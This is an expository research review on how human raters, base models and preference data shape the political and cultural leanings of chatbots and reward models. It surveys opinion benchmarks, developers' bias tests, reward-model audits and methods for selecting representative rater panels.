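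That number does not apply to every model. Reward models based on Qwen favored relationships even more strongly than those based on Gemma, and they still differed from the Llama models when trained on the most data. Two reward models from other researchers still showed a clear gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

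By this standard, Anthropic's 160,000 comparisons from 2022 would have been enough to weaken the base model's influence considerably in some cases, and Meta's 1.4 million for Llama 2 might have weakened it further. The few thousand ratings that Ali and colleagues used would not have been enough. However, one-word answers about the greatest thing ever are a narrow test, and we can't tell from the word a reward model scores highest how a finished chatbot will discuss divorce or taxes.

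### Changing the ratings and the base model together

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons, using either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations. They then tested how the models balance honesty and kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that deserves only one or two stars, and the model picks what to tell them from eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gives to being informative and to making the other person feel good.

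Qwen and Llama both became more informative after training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, than after training on Anthropic's preference data. Anthropic's data made them give more weight to the other person's feelings. Qwen remained more informative than Llama whichever dataset the researchers used. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models did not converge after that.

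Murthy and colleagues concluded that the base model may matter more than the feedback, but their design probably understates the role of feedback. The PPO versions all used the same ready-made reward model, which had learned from parts of both datasets, so only the DPO versions learned directly from different sets of preferences. The two datasets also contain different prompts and answers, and one set of preferences came from people and the other from a model, so differences between them can't be attributed to the raters alone.

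Both studies give reason not to attribute the differences between companies' models to raters alone. A Llama-based chatbot might praise independence and a Gemma-based one might praise family even if their developers used identical ratings. But once a developer has chosen a base model, its lean doesn't depend on who does the rating, and a different rater pool could still move the finished model in either direction.

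## Opinion surveys put to released models

Outsiders can ask a company's chatbot the questions that pollsters ask the public, even though they can't retrain it with different raters. If its answers resemble one group's far more than another's, that is evidence that its values are skewed, but it doesn't show what caused the skew.

The best-known survey of this kind is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions came from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and covered subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew's records show how each of 60 US demographic groups answered. The researchers called the resulting dataset OpinionQA.

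### How the comparison works

The researchers showed each model a question with lettered options and read off the probability it gave to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next word. They left out the option to refuse, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and compared the result with the shares of people who chose each option:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1), averaged over all questions

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of shifting that turns one set of percentages into the other. Shifting 10% of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to W, and shifting them by two adds 0.2. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

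Suppose a poll asks how much people worry about climate change (the numbers are invented):

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liberals** | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| **Conservatives** | 15% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| **Firm model** | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Undecided model** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

W is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals. After one option, the firm model's total is 99% and the liberals' is 60%, a gap of 0.39. The next two gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so W is 0.59 and the score is 1 − 0.59/3, or about 0.80. The firm model scores only 0.42 against conservatives.

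The undecided model scores 0.70 for similarity to liberals and 0.92 for similarity to conservatives. It may be choosing letters at random, but it looks conservative because the conservatives in this example are more evenly divided. If the two groups are the same size, it also matches the whole population better than the firm model does (0.89 versus 0.61). A base model that can barely interpret a question can therefore look more representative than a fine-tuned model that gives a definite answer.

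### What the 2023 survey found

These are some of the scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
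| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The base model matched moderates and people on low incomes best. The tuned model matched liberals and high earners best, but it matched every group in the table less closely than the base model did. OpenAI's tuned models also leaned toward well-educated and non-religious people, while AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models.

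Much of the drop came from text-davinci-003 giving one option a probability above 99% on most questions. Its approval of Joe Biden, then the US president, was over 99%. Santurkar and colleagues described this as close to a caricature of liberal opinion, since real liberals disagree with one another. The model's lean also varied by topic, and its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

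The base models' high scores are somewhat suspect. The best match for every ideological and income group was ada, a small and weak base model, as one would expect if the measure rewards indecision. The researchers checked that their results held up when they reworded the prompts and reordered the options. But they had to rely on incomplete public descriptions of the models, so davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than fine-tuning.

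All nine models matched the opinions of some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and Mormons. The survey of InstructGPT's raters found nobody aged 65 or over. The rater pool can't be the only cause of the poor match with that age group, though, because base models had no raters and also matched it poorly.

### Opinions in other countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built an international version, GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with both human feedback and Constitutional AI, and compared its probabilities with the average answers in each country. (Their distance measure ignores the order of the options.)

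The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ greatly from Americans' answers. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

The model's answers moved closer to Russian opinion when it was asked how a Russian would respond, but not when the questions were asked in Russian. Asking how a Russian would respond sometimes led the model to exaggerate Russian views. It gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view that only about 31% of Russians expressed.

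Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used GlobalOpinionQA to compare models before and after tuning. They chose the 245 questions that people in all seven of their selected countries had answered. For each model, they subtracted its agreement with another country from its agreement with the United States:

| US agreement minus agreement with | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
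|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Three other chat models, built on Llama 2 or Mistral, showed similar small shifts. All of the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning, and more with Americans afterward. There was no significant change relative to Germany or Australia.

### Do newer models still lean this way?

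In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models an abstract questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered to the left of the average member. They agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Chinese and Western models took similar positions.

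Barmettler then asked nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the questions in the main condition, which left eight models. Most of these matched centrist or center-right parties best. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the center-right FDP was 6 points lower. Part of this change comes from switching from four possible answers to two, but that alone would not change which party a model matched best.

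One explanation is that the models are cautious about change. Left-wing parties more often recommended voting for change, so a model that prefers the status quo agrees with them less often without becoming more right-wing. Grok approved only three of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. The result weakens any claim that a questionnaire reveals how a model will judge actual policies, though the questionnaire may still have been right about abstract principles.

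The gap by age may have narrowed. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports average *OpinionQA* scores across five newer models of 85.1 out of 100 for people aged 18–29 and 82.7 for those aged 65 or over. For Claude 3.5, the difference was only 0.4 points. But these scores measure how accurately the models predicted each group's answers, not how closely the models' own answers matched them.

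### Multiple choice and free writing

Few people ask a chatbot to reply with a single letter, and a model that picks "agree" when it must choose might write a balanced essay if allowed. In the 2023 survey, tuned models refused as few as 1–2% of the questions, although their developers had encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues. In one of Durmus and colleagues' examples, the model chose "depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it did not make moral judgments, but a score based on letters does not count that addition.

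Wording is a related problem. Barmettler cites 2024 research by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who found that results on the Political Compass, a popular online test, swing with the phrasing of the prompt. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study in which base models' answers varied so much that surveys could not measure their bias. That would undermine many comparisons of models before and after tuning. By contrast, Barmettler also cites 2026 work by Sakhawat and colleagues, who attributed over 90% of the variation in scores to which model was answering and under 2% to phrasing. Comparisons between finished models may therefore be sounder than comparisons with base models.

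In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their tuned versions each answer 59 Pew questions about economics in their own words, as if in an interview. Another model sorted the replies into Pew's answer options. The researchers did this once without specifying who was being interviewed and once for each of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

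When converted to the OpinionQA scale, the base models' scores averaged 0.85–0.86 and the tuned models' 0.77–0.81. Splitting the answers evenly would have scored 0.81. The tuned models did about as well as that or worse, while the base models did better, which indecision alone can't explain. The tuned models also repeated themselves far more and exaggerated the differences between groups to roughly twice their real size. Reading probabilities from lettered options led to the same main conclusions.

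The multiple-choice format therefore doesn't fully explain why opinion narrows after tuning. However, the tuned models were playing survey participants, which they don't do when a user asks for advice. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentages directly, tuned models usually did better than base models. Tuned models may be able to estimate how opinion is divided and still give much the same answer every time.

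### Developers test their own models

Developers have moved toward written answers in their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticizes multiple-choice tests for covering only a small part of everyday use. The company's own test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic written from five political angles. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and political opinions presented as the model's own.

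OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The company also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred did, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of political responses.

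Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favor of a policy and one for an essay against it. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether both get equally good help. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives these results for 1,350 pairs:

| Model | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
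| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran the Claude models with a system prompt (standing instructions) telling them to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the conditions were not quite equal. GPT-5, acting as a second grader, agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders' results differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that did not do what the user had asked.

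These results do not contradict the surveys, because the companies' tests measure skew against a policy of neutrality rather than against a population's views. A chatbot could write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when forced to choose. Both companies also used their own models as graders, and a model may miss a slant it shares.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral, so some of the slant users perceive depends on the prompt, which has nothing to do with raters.

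### Did raters teach chatbots to say "delve"?

Word choice seems easier to trace than political opinion. After ChatGPT's release, "delve" and a few other words suddenly became much more common in scientific writing. In April 2024, Alex Hern of The Guardian suggested that outsourced raters in Africa were shaping chatbots' English by rewarding words that are common in their own dialects.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 scientific abstracts and compared their word use. From the base version to the tuned one, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that other researchers had identified as overused by chatbots, 28 were more common in the tuned version.

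They then recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of abstracts. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words that tuning had made more common and the other had few. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the abstract with more of these words.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55%. For that model, they report a significant difference from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%.

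The details also fit the theory poorly. Participants chose the wordier option only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most. The researchers could not test "delve" because they had removed abstracts containing the most notorious chatbot words, in case participants recognized them.

Under the formula for ideal fine-tuning, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a real preference of only 52.4% would lead a model with no initial preference to give the favored version 72% of the time. Human feedback therefore remains a plausible cause of word overuse. But Llama's tuning also used example answers, many written by other models, which could have introduced the same words.

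The claim about countries has even less support. The experiment had no American or British comparison group, so it can't show that Africans like these words more than anyone else does. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and suggest that raters' youth could matter instead, or that people who skim unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. They also note that follow-up work had not confirmed the dialect theory.

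*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) builds on this result. It examines chatbots' tendency to correct a statement nobody made ("not X, but Y") and concludes that human feedback is probably the decisive cause. The paper acknowledges that it infers this from research on single words and has no comparison between base and tuned models.

### Why released models reveal little about their raters

Political values are harder to trace than the use of "delve", which software can count and researchers could compare with a base model. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups resembling the young, educated raters in the InstructGPT survey. They warned against concluding that the models had recovered the raters' views, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's products were not public. The survey had few American respondents and no figures on politics, so it can't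 directly explain a match with American liberals. The researchers who wrote the raters' instructions were probably young and educated too, so the models may reflect their views instead.

The Anthropic model is better documented. Durmus and colleagues report that its human feedback came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The model still did not reflect the range of American opinion on democracy and the economy. The team also varied the amount of training on human feedback and was surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. This is evidence against raters being the main source of the model's lean, though only for one model, whose written principles also shaped its answers.

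In Ryan and colleagues' comparison, only Llama 2 Chat had learned from human preferences. The other three chat models had learned from GPT-4's ratings, and they also moved toward American opinion. Raters hired for those three models can't explain the shift, because there were none at that stage. GPT-4's ratings might have reflected the preferences of OpenAI's raters, the instructions GPT-4 was given, or its pre-training text. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 Chat that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused that model's shift.

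Rater demographics also don't easily explain why Chinese and Western models are similar, unless companies in both places hired similar raters. Barmettler considers preference training the leading explanation and thinks the convergence is evidence against pre-training as the cause. But the models may also have learned from much of the same internet text, or from one another's answers.

Developers also influence models' values deliberately. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for showing written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. AI companies also face outside pressure from the Trump administration's procurement rules and from complaints about bias, Fortune (2025) reports. If a model becomes more neutral between two releases, its company may have changed the rules and kept the same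 raters.

Outsiders would need the model from each stage of training, the instructions, the example answers and the individual ratings to separate these causes. They would also need to know which prompts the raters saw, but Chalkidis found that companies reveal little about how they select prompts or filter the data. A survey of only the finished model can detect a skew but cannot show whether different raters would have prevented it.

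## Audits of reward models and preference data

Developers can look for a skew before a chatbot is finished by auditing the reward model or the preference data used to train it. A survey of the finished chatbot comes too late to prevent the skew. Outsiders can also audit the reward model or the data when a developer releases either one.

### Whose opinions do reward models match?

A reward model can't refuse a question or change the subject, because its only output is a score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven public reward models 493 questions from OpinionQA, the collection of American polls that Santurkar and colleagues had put to chatbots. Each reward model scored every possible answer to each question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages:

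share of an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

Elle then compared these percentages with the opinions of 60 groups, scoring a perfect match as 1, and ran a similar test on PRISM data.

How well a reward model matched a group depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the reward models' match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. However, different reward models tended to match the same groups best. In OpinionQA, the average correlation between two reward models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The best-matched groups included Southerners, people with little formal education and people earning under $30,000.

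The reward models match low earners, which makes them more like OpenAI's base model than its tuned chatbots, perhaps because of how Elle converted scores into percentages. Suppose a reward model assigns scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 to the four answers in the earlier climate change example, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The table compares this model with the same invented liberals and conservatives.

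| | Percentages for the four answers | Match with liberals | Match with conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original scores** | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| **Scores divided by ten** | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Dividing the scores by ten keeps the answers in the same order. If the developer also divided the penalty strength β by ten, ideal fine-tuning would produce the same chatbot. Yet the first reward model looks liberal and the second looks conservative. Elle relies more on the ranking of groups than on how closely each group matches, but the ranking also reverses in this example. Some of the consistency between reward models could therefore come from closely spaced scores, which match evenly divided groups best, as an undecided chatbot's answers do.

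Elle also tried to steer the reward models toward particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait that defines the group, along with its answer. The effects were very small, and reward models usually matched a group better without the extra text. Most of these results date from 2024, and newer reward models may be easier to steer.

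### Gaps in agreement between groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used people's actual ratings of chatbot answers. They took every pair of answers that a PRISM participant had scored and checked whether a reward model put the two in the same order. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs on which this happened, and the gap is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. They tested nine reward models:

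| Trait | Range of gaps (percentage points) | Average gap | Smallest group compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 11.6 | 3 people (Sikh) |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 7.7 | 5 people (basic) |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 5.9 | 43 people (Middle East) |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 5.8 | 8 people (Indigenous) |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 3.7 | 95 people (65 or over) |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 2.5 | 20 people (non-binary) |

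The two largest gaps are for the traits with the smallest groups, so they may partly reflect chance. Agreement rates are less reliable for small groups, which makes those groups more likely to have the highest or lowest rate, and the gap is the difference between those two rates. I roughly estimate that chance alone would produce a gap of about seven points between religions even if the reward model agreed equally well with all of them. The results for location are more trustworthy. Each location had at least 43 participants, and the differences were significant for eight of the nine reward models, although the test treated many ratings from the same person as independent.

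Even a real gap has several possible causes. One group's prompts may have produced answers that were harder to tell apart. A group that scores erratically will also agree less with any reward model. Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven worldwide distribution of raters causes the gap, but did not test this. Two reward models built on the same Mistral model had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points after training on different data, so the data probably matter. Christian and colleagues showed with Llama and Gemma that the base model can matter too.

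In a second test, the team had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would. Answers written as a non-religious person scored 0.9 points higher than those written as a Buddhist, enough to win 71% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. Because language models wrote the answers, the result shows how a reward model scores a language model's impression of Buddhists, rather than what Buddhists themselves would write.

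Li and colleagues then tried a fix called FaRM, which retrains a reward model to score answers written for different groups equally, with a penalty for changing the model too much. For a Llama reward model, the average gap between groups across nine traits fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. Its average score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, also fell, from 90.9 to 82.3.

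That is a lot to give up, and a smaller gap is not always an improvement, because a reward model that guessed at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement did rise for groups the reward model had served poorly, while it fell slightly for some others.

Accuracy and equal treatment don't always conflict. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences between groups in all eight leading reward models it tested, but two of the best performers had the smallest differences.

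### Changing one detail at a time

Groups differ in many ways at once, so some audits change a single detail and keep the rest the same. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models sometimes reversed their choice between two answers when text was converted into African American Language. In one example, the only change to a sentence about equality is from "respect" to "respeck". The reward model may have reacted to the unusual spelling rather than the dialect, but someone who writes that way would be at a disadvantage in either case.

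*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) keeps the answer identical and changes the person in the prompt. A recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave the same answer a higher score on average when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This bonus cancels out in training, which compares answers to the same prompt. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the person in the prompt, which is more harmful because it would teach a chatbot to treat groups differently.

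### Reading preferences out of the data

Tests of a reward model can't identify the ratings responsible for a skew. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that looks for patterns in the preference data itself:

1. Software converts both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair.
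2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't fit.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

The first two steps show how the answers in a dataset differ, and therefore which preferences raters could express. In PRISM, for example, answers differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In another dataset, Community Alignment, they differed more in content, probably because its creators had asked a model for answers with diverse values. These steps don't use the ratings, so a developer can run them before paying for any.

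The third step produced these results, among others:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| LMArena (a public site for comparing chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
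| PRISM | States a firm opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

Anthropic's workers and LMArena's users had nearly opposite preferences about how a chatbot should respond to dangerous requests. Many developers mix the two datasets and so train on contradictory preferences. Movva and colleagues reversed the ratings on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which users had most clearly favored unsafe answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data chose the safe answer 46.2% of the time, up from 8.9% without the correction, in a test where guessing would score 25%. Its other abilities did not noticeably change. The correction replaces the users' values with the researchers', which a developer should do openly.

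The sustainability result shows how a skew can appear without any rater holding the value it suggests. About 75% of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they were probably not hostile to environmentalism. The researchers read the examples and found that the rejected answers brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these ratings might still learn to penalize the subject everywhere, even when users ask about it.

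Only the Community Alignment dataset had enough ratings per person to compare individual raters. Its raters disagreed most about formatting. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Raters' reactions to sustainability and to spiritual reflections differed by politics, and their reactions to traditional, cautious advice differed by country. The paper reports that these differences were statistically significant but doesn't give their size.

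The method also misses some of what a reward model learns. On average, its features captured 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, but only 30% on Anthropic's comparisons. A value that influenced a few hundred ratings might not appear among the 32 features.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) takes a simpler approach, using a language model to propose principles that might explain the choices in individual preference pairs. Software groups similar principles, and a model then tests which best predict the ratings. The result is a short list that people can inspect for bias.

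Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features from each dataset with their own method and ten principles with the other. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the ratings, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were often general, such as a preference for direct and specific answers, and none captured LMArena users' dislike of refusals. The researchers were testing their own method on a measure they had chosen, and they acknowledge that the two methods can complement each other.

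A third method, *Value Imprint* (Ike Obi and colleagues, 2024), begins with a taxonomy of human values, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). A fixed list makes datasets easier to compare, but an audit based on one will probably miss any preference not on the list, such as a dislike of irrelevant advice about sustainability.

### When written principles leave the choice to raters

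Buyl and colleagues start with written principles and measure how often those principles settle which answer is better. When the principles don't settle it, the rater has what the researchers call discretion, much as a judge does when laws conflict or don't cover a case.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot about being tired and unable to concentrate, and the principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. (The example is adapted from the paper.)

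| First answer | Second answer | What the principles imply | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmly recommends a doctor | Lists frightening diseases and gives no advice | All that apply favor the first answer | Consensus |
| Recommends a doctor and mentions a possible brain tumor | Promises that the user is healthy | Accuracy and referral favor the first, reducing anxiety favors the second | Conflict |
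| Calmly recommends a doctor | Gives the same advice as a list | None favors either answer | Indifference |

The share of pairs on which the principles conflict or favor neither answer shows how much discretion raters have. Raters' choices when principles conflict show which ones they put first. When all the applicable principles favor the same answer and a rater picks the other, the researchers call the choice arbitrary.

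Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. They concluded that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets the arbitrary choices as raters misreading or ignoring the principles.

That interpretation doesn't fit Anthropic's workers very well, because they never received the principles and so could hardly have misread them. A choice that looks arbitrary may also reflect a reasonable judgment based on something missing from the list, or a mistake in deciding what each principle implies.

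Reward models fine-tuned on human ratings ranked principles much as the raters did, but language models trained with those reward models did not always do so. The released versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed considerably from the raters in how they resolved conflicts between principles. A company that replaces its raters with such a model may therefore change which principles take priority, even if it keeps the same written list.

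The three categories could also make demographic comparisons more useful. If two groups differ mainly on consensus pairs, clearer instructions might help. If they differ on conflict pairs, they probably weigh the principles differently, and the developer has to decide which weighting to use.

### An audit a developer could run

These methods can be combined into one audit, provided that the developer plans for it before collecting ratings:

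| Step | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Count how many ratings each person and group supplied | A code for each rater, linked to background and values |
| Check whether raters are consistent | Some items that each rater sees twice |
| Compare agreement within and between groups | Items rated by several people from each group |
| Measure the reward model's accuracy for each group | Ratings kept out of training, with the rater's group |
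| Retrain with one group left out | All training ratings, with the rater's group |
| Test against people outside the pool | New ratings from the target population |

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide a large difference between groups. Here is an invented case:

| | Share of ratings | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 75% | 76% |
| **Group B** | 25% | 60% |
| **Everyone** | 100% | 72% |

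The overall figure is 0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 60% = 72%, about what InstructGPT's reward models achieved, so nobody who saw only that figure would suspect a problem. With 250 test ratings from group B, its 60% would have a margin of error of about six points, small enough to confirm the gap, but with 25 ratings the margin would be about 19 points.

The developer has to find out whether 60% accuracy on group B's choices is a failure. Suppose the group splits 60–40 on every pair of answers. Two members chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time, and no reward model could predict the members' choices with more than 60% accuracy. If the group splits 75–25, two members would agree 62.5% of the time, and a good reward model could reach 75%. The model's low accuracy on group B is evidence of skew only in the second case, so the audit also needs to measure how often members of the group agree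 with each other.

A developer can measure how much a group of raters influences a reward model by training one model on all the ratings and another without that group's ratings, then comparing how the two score answers to contested moral questions. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this influence because moral questions make up a small part of most datasets. Removing the group also shrinks the dataset, so if the group supplied a quarter of the ratings, the developer should train several more reward models, each with a random quarter removed. If leaving out the group changes the scores no more than these random cuts do, its members' views made little detectable difference.

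The first five steps can't reveal a skew in the rater pool as a whole. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a cautious one, but only 45% of the public do. A reward model that scores the blunt answer higher will correctly predict 55% of the pool's test ratings, while one that scores the cautious answer higher, as most of the public would, will predict only 45%. The developer will probably reject the second model as less accurate.

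A developer that wants its model to reflect the public therefore needs the last step, new ratings from the target population. A random sample of 1,000 people would be enough to measure the split on each question to within about three percentage points, and the developer could limit the test to a few dozen contested questions. If the standard is a written policy instead, the developer should compare the reward model's choices with the policy.

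### What stands in the way

Outsiders can rarely audit preference data for rater effects, because public datasets usually contain only prompts, answers and choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps are often available, but rater IDs are unreliable and task assignment records are often missing. Without reliable rater IDs, an auditor can't tell whether 1,000 similar choices came from 1,000 people or from one.

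Many raters also label few of the same items. Lai and colleagues get around this by describing each rater by the range of mismatches between the rater's labels and a model's predictions. However, two raters can be equally far from a model in opposite directions, so this method can't replace shared items.

Developers hold more of the data but may have made some of it unusable. OpenAI's survey of its summarization raters was anonymous, which protected respondents but prevented anyone from linking their survey responses to their ratings. A company could use codes instead of names and let only a small audit team link the two. Even then, a table showing how the only Sikh in a pool judged answers about religion would identify that person to colleagues.

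Small rater pools make differences between groups harder to interpret. If a developer divided 40 raters into the 30 groups that Google used for DIVE, each group would have one or two people, and any gap in the reward model's accuracy would reflect those individuals more than their group.

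## Tests of methods that reduce skew

A developer that finds a skew can change whose ratings count, which answers raters compare, how training treats disagreement, or the written rules. Researchers have tested all four, mostly on small models, and it is often unclear why a method worked.

### Choosing a representative panel

Recruiting new raters is slow, so a developer might first try to draw a representative sample from its existing pool. Sana and colleagues did this with sortition, the use of a lottery to choose members of a public body such as a citizens' assembly. They wanted the raters chosen from PRISM's international pool to match the US adult population.

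1. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The panel had 145 members, the most for which the pool could meet every quota, and each category could be up to a tenth above or below its target. A group that makes up 10% of the population therefore needed 14 or 15 members.
2. An algorithm from research on citizens' assemblies set up a lottery among the panels that met the quotas. It makes the smallest chance of selection that any rater has as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.
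3. For the "hard panel", the researchers drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices. For the "soft panel", they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of selection, which averaged about 10%.

Both versions give each rater one voice, so someone who made 100 comparisons doesn't count ten times as much as someone who made ten. To do this, training averages the loss (the prediction error) over each rater's comparisons before combining raters:

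soft-panel loss = sum of (rater's chance of selection × rater's average loss) / sum of all the chances of selection

Averaging the losses of every possible hard panel, weighted by its chance of being drawn, gives exactly the same number.

The researchers used DPO to fine-tune Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then tested the models against a constitution, or list of principles, that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. These are the results for the largest model:

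| Ratings used for training | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average points (0 for last place, 4 for first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.49 |

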